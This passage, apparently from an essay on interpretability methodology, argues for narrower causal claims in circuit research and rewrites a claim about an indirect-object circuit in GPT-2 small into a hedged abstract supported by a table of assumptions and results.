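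Interpretability researchers face a similar risk when they ask language models to describe features or summarise experiments. McCormick recommends publishing a short "mechanism card" with every proposed mechanism, listing its assumptions, what they leave open, and at least one result that would refute it. If several mechanisms remain possible, researchers should report all of them, or the range of answers they imply. McCormick accepts that partial evidence can rule out explanations and justify action, as long as nobody presents it as the discovery of a unique mechanism.

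### Rewriting a claim

Lin and Liu sketch how Wang and colleagues could have presented their circuit for indirect objects. The abstract would make a causal claim that assumes the circuit contains every pathway and that patching activates no others. But later searches found very different circuits that also do the task, so the first assumption is hard to defend. A narrower claim that doesn't need that assumption would be better.

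Suppose a researcher finds the first of Chen and colleagues' two large circuits in GPT-2 small and writes, "We have discovered the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects." The results reported earlier support a more limited claim.

| Part of the claim | What the researcher can say |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The share of test sentences on which the circuit gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one |
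| Intervention | Replacing everything outside the circuit with zeros |
| Result | 100%, using 1,158 of about 32,500 connections |
| Assumption needed to generalise | Other sentences resemble the test sentences |
| Assumption needed to describe normal operation | The circuit works in the same way when the rest of the network is intact |
| Remaining range | Between 0 and 96 of the 1,158 connections belong to every circuit that passes |

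At most 96 connections are indispensable, because the second circuit also scores 100% and shares only 96 connections with the first. The number could be as low as 0, because nobody has proved that any of them is indispensable.

The abstract could then read: "We found 1,158 connections in GPT-2 small that are enough to choose the right name in all our test sentences when we set everything else to zero. Other sets also pass this test, and at most 96 of these connections appear in every set that does. We have not established that the intact network uses them in the same way."
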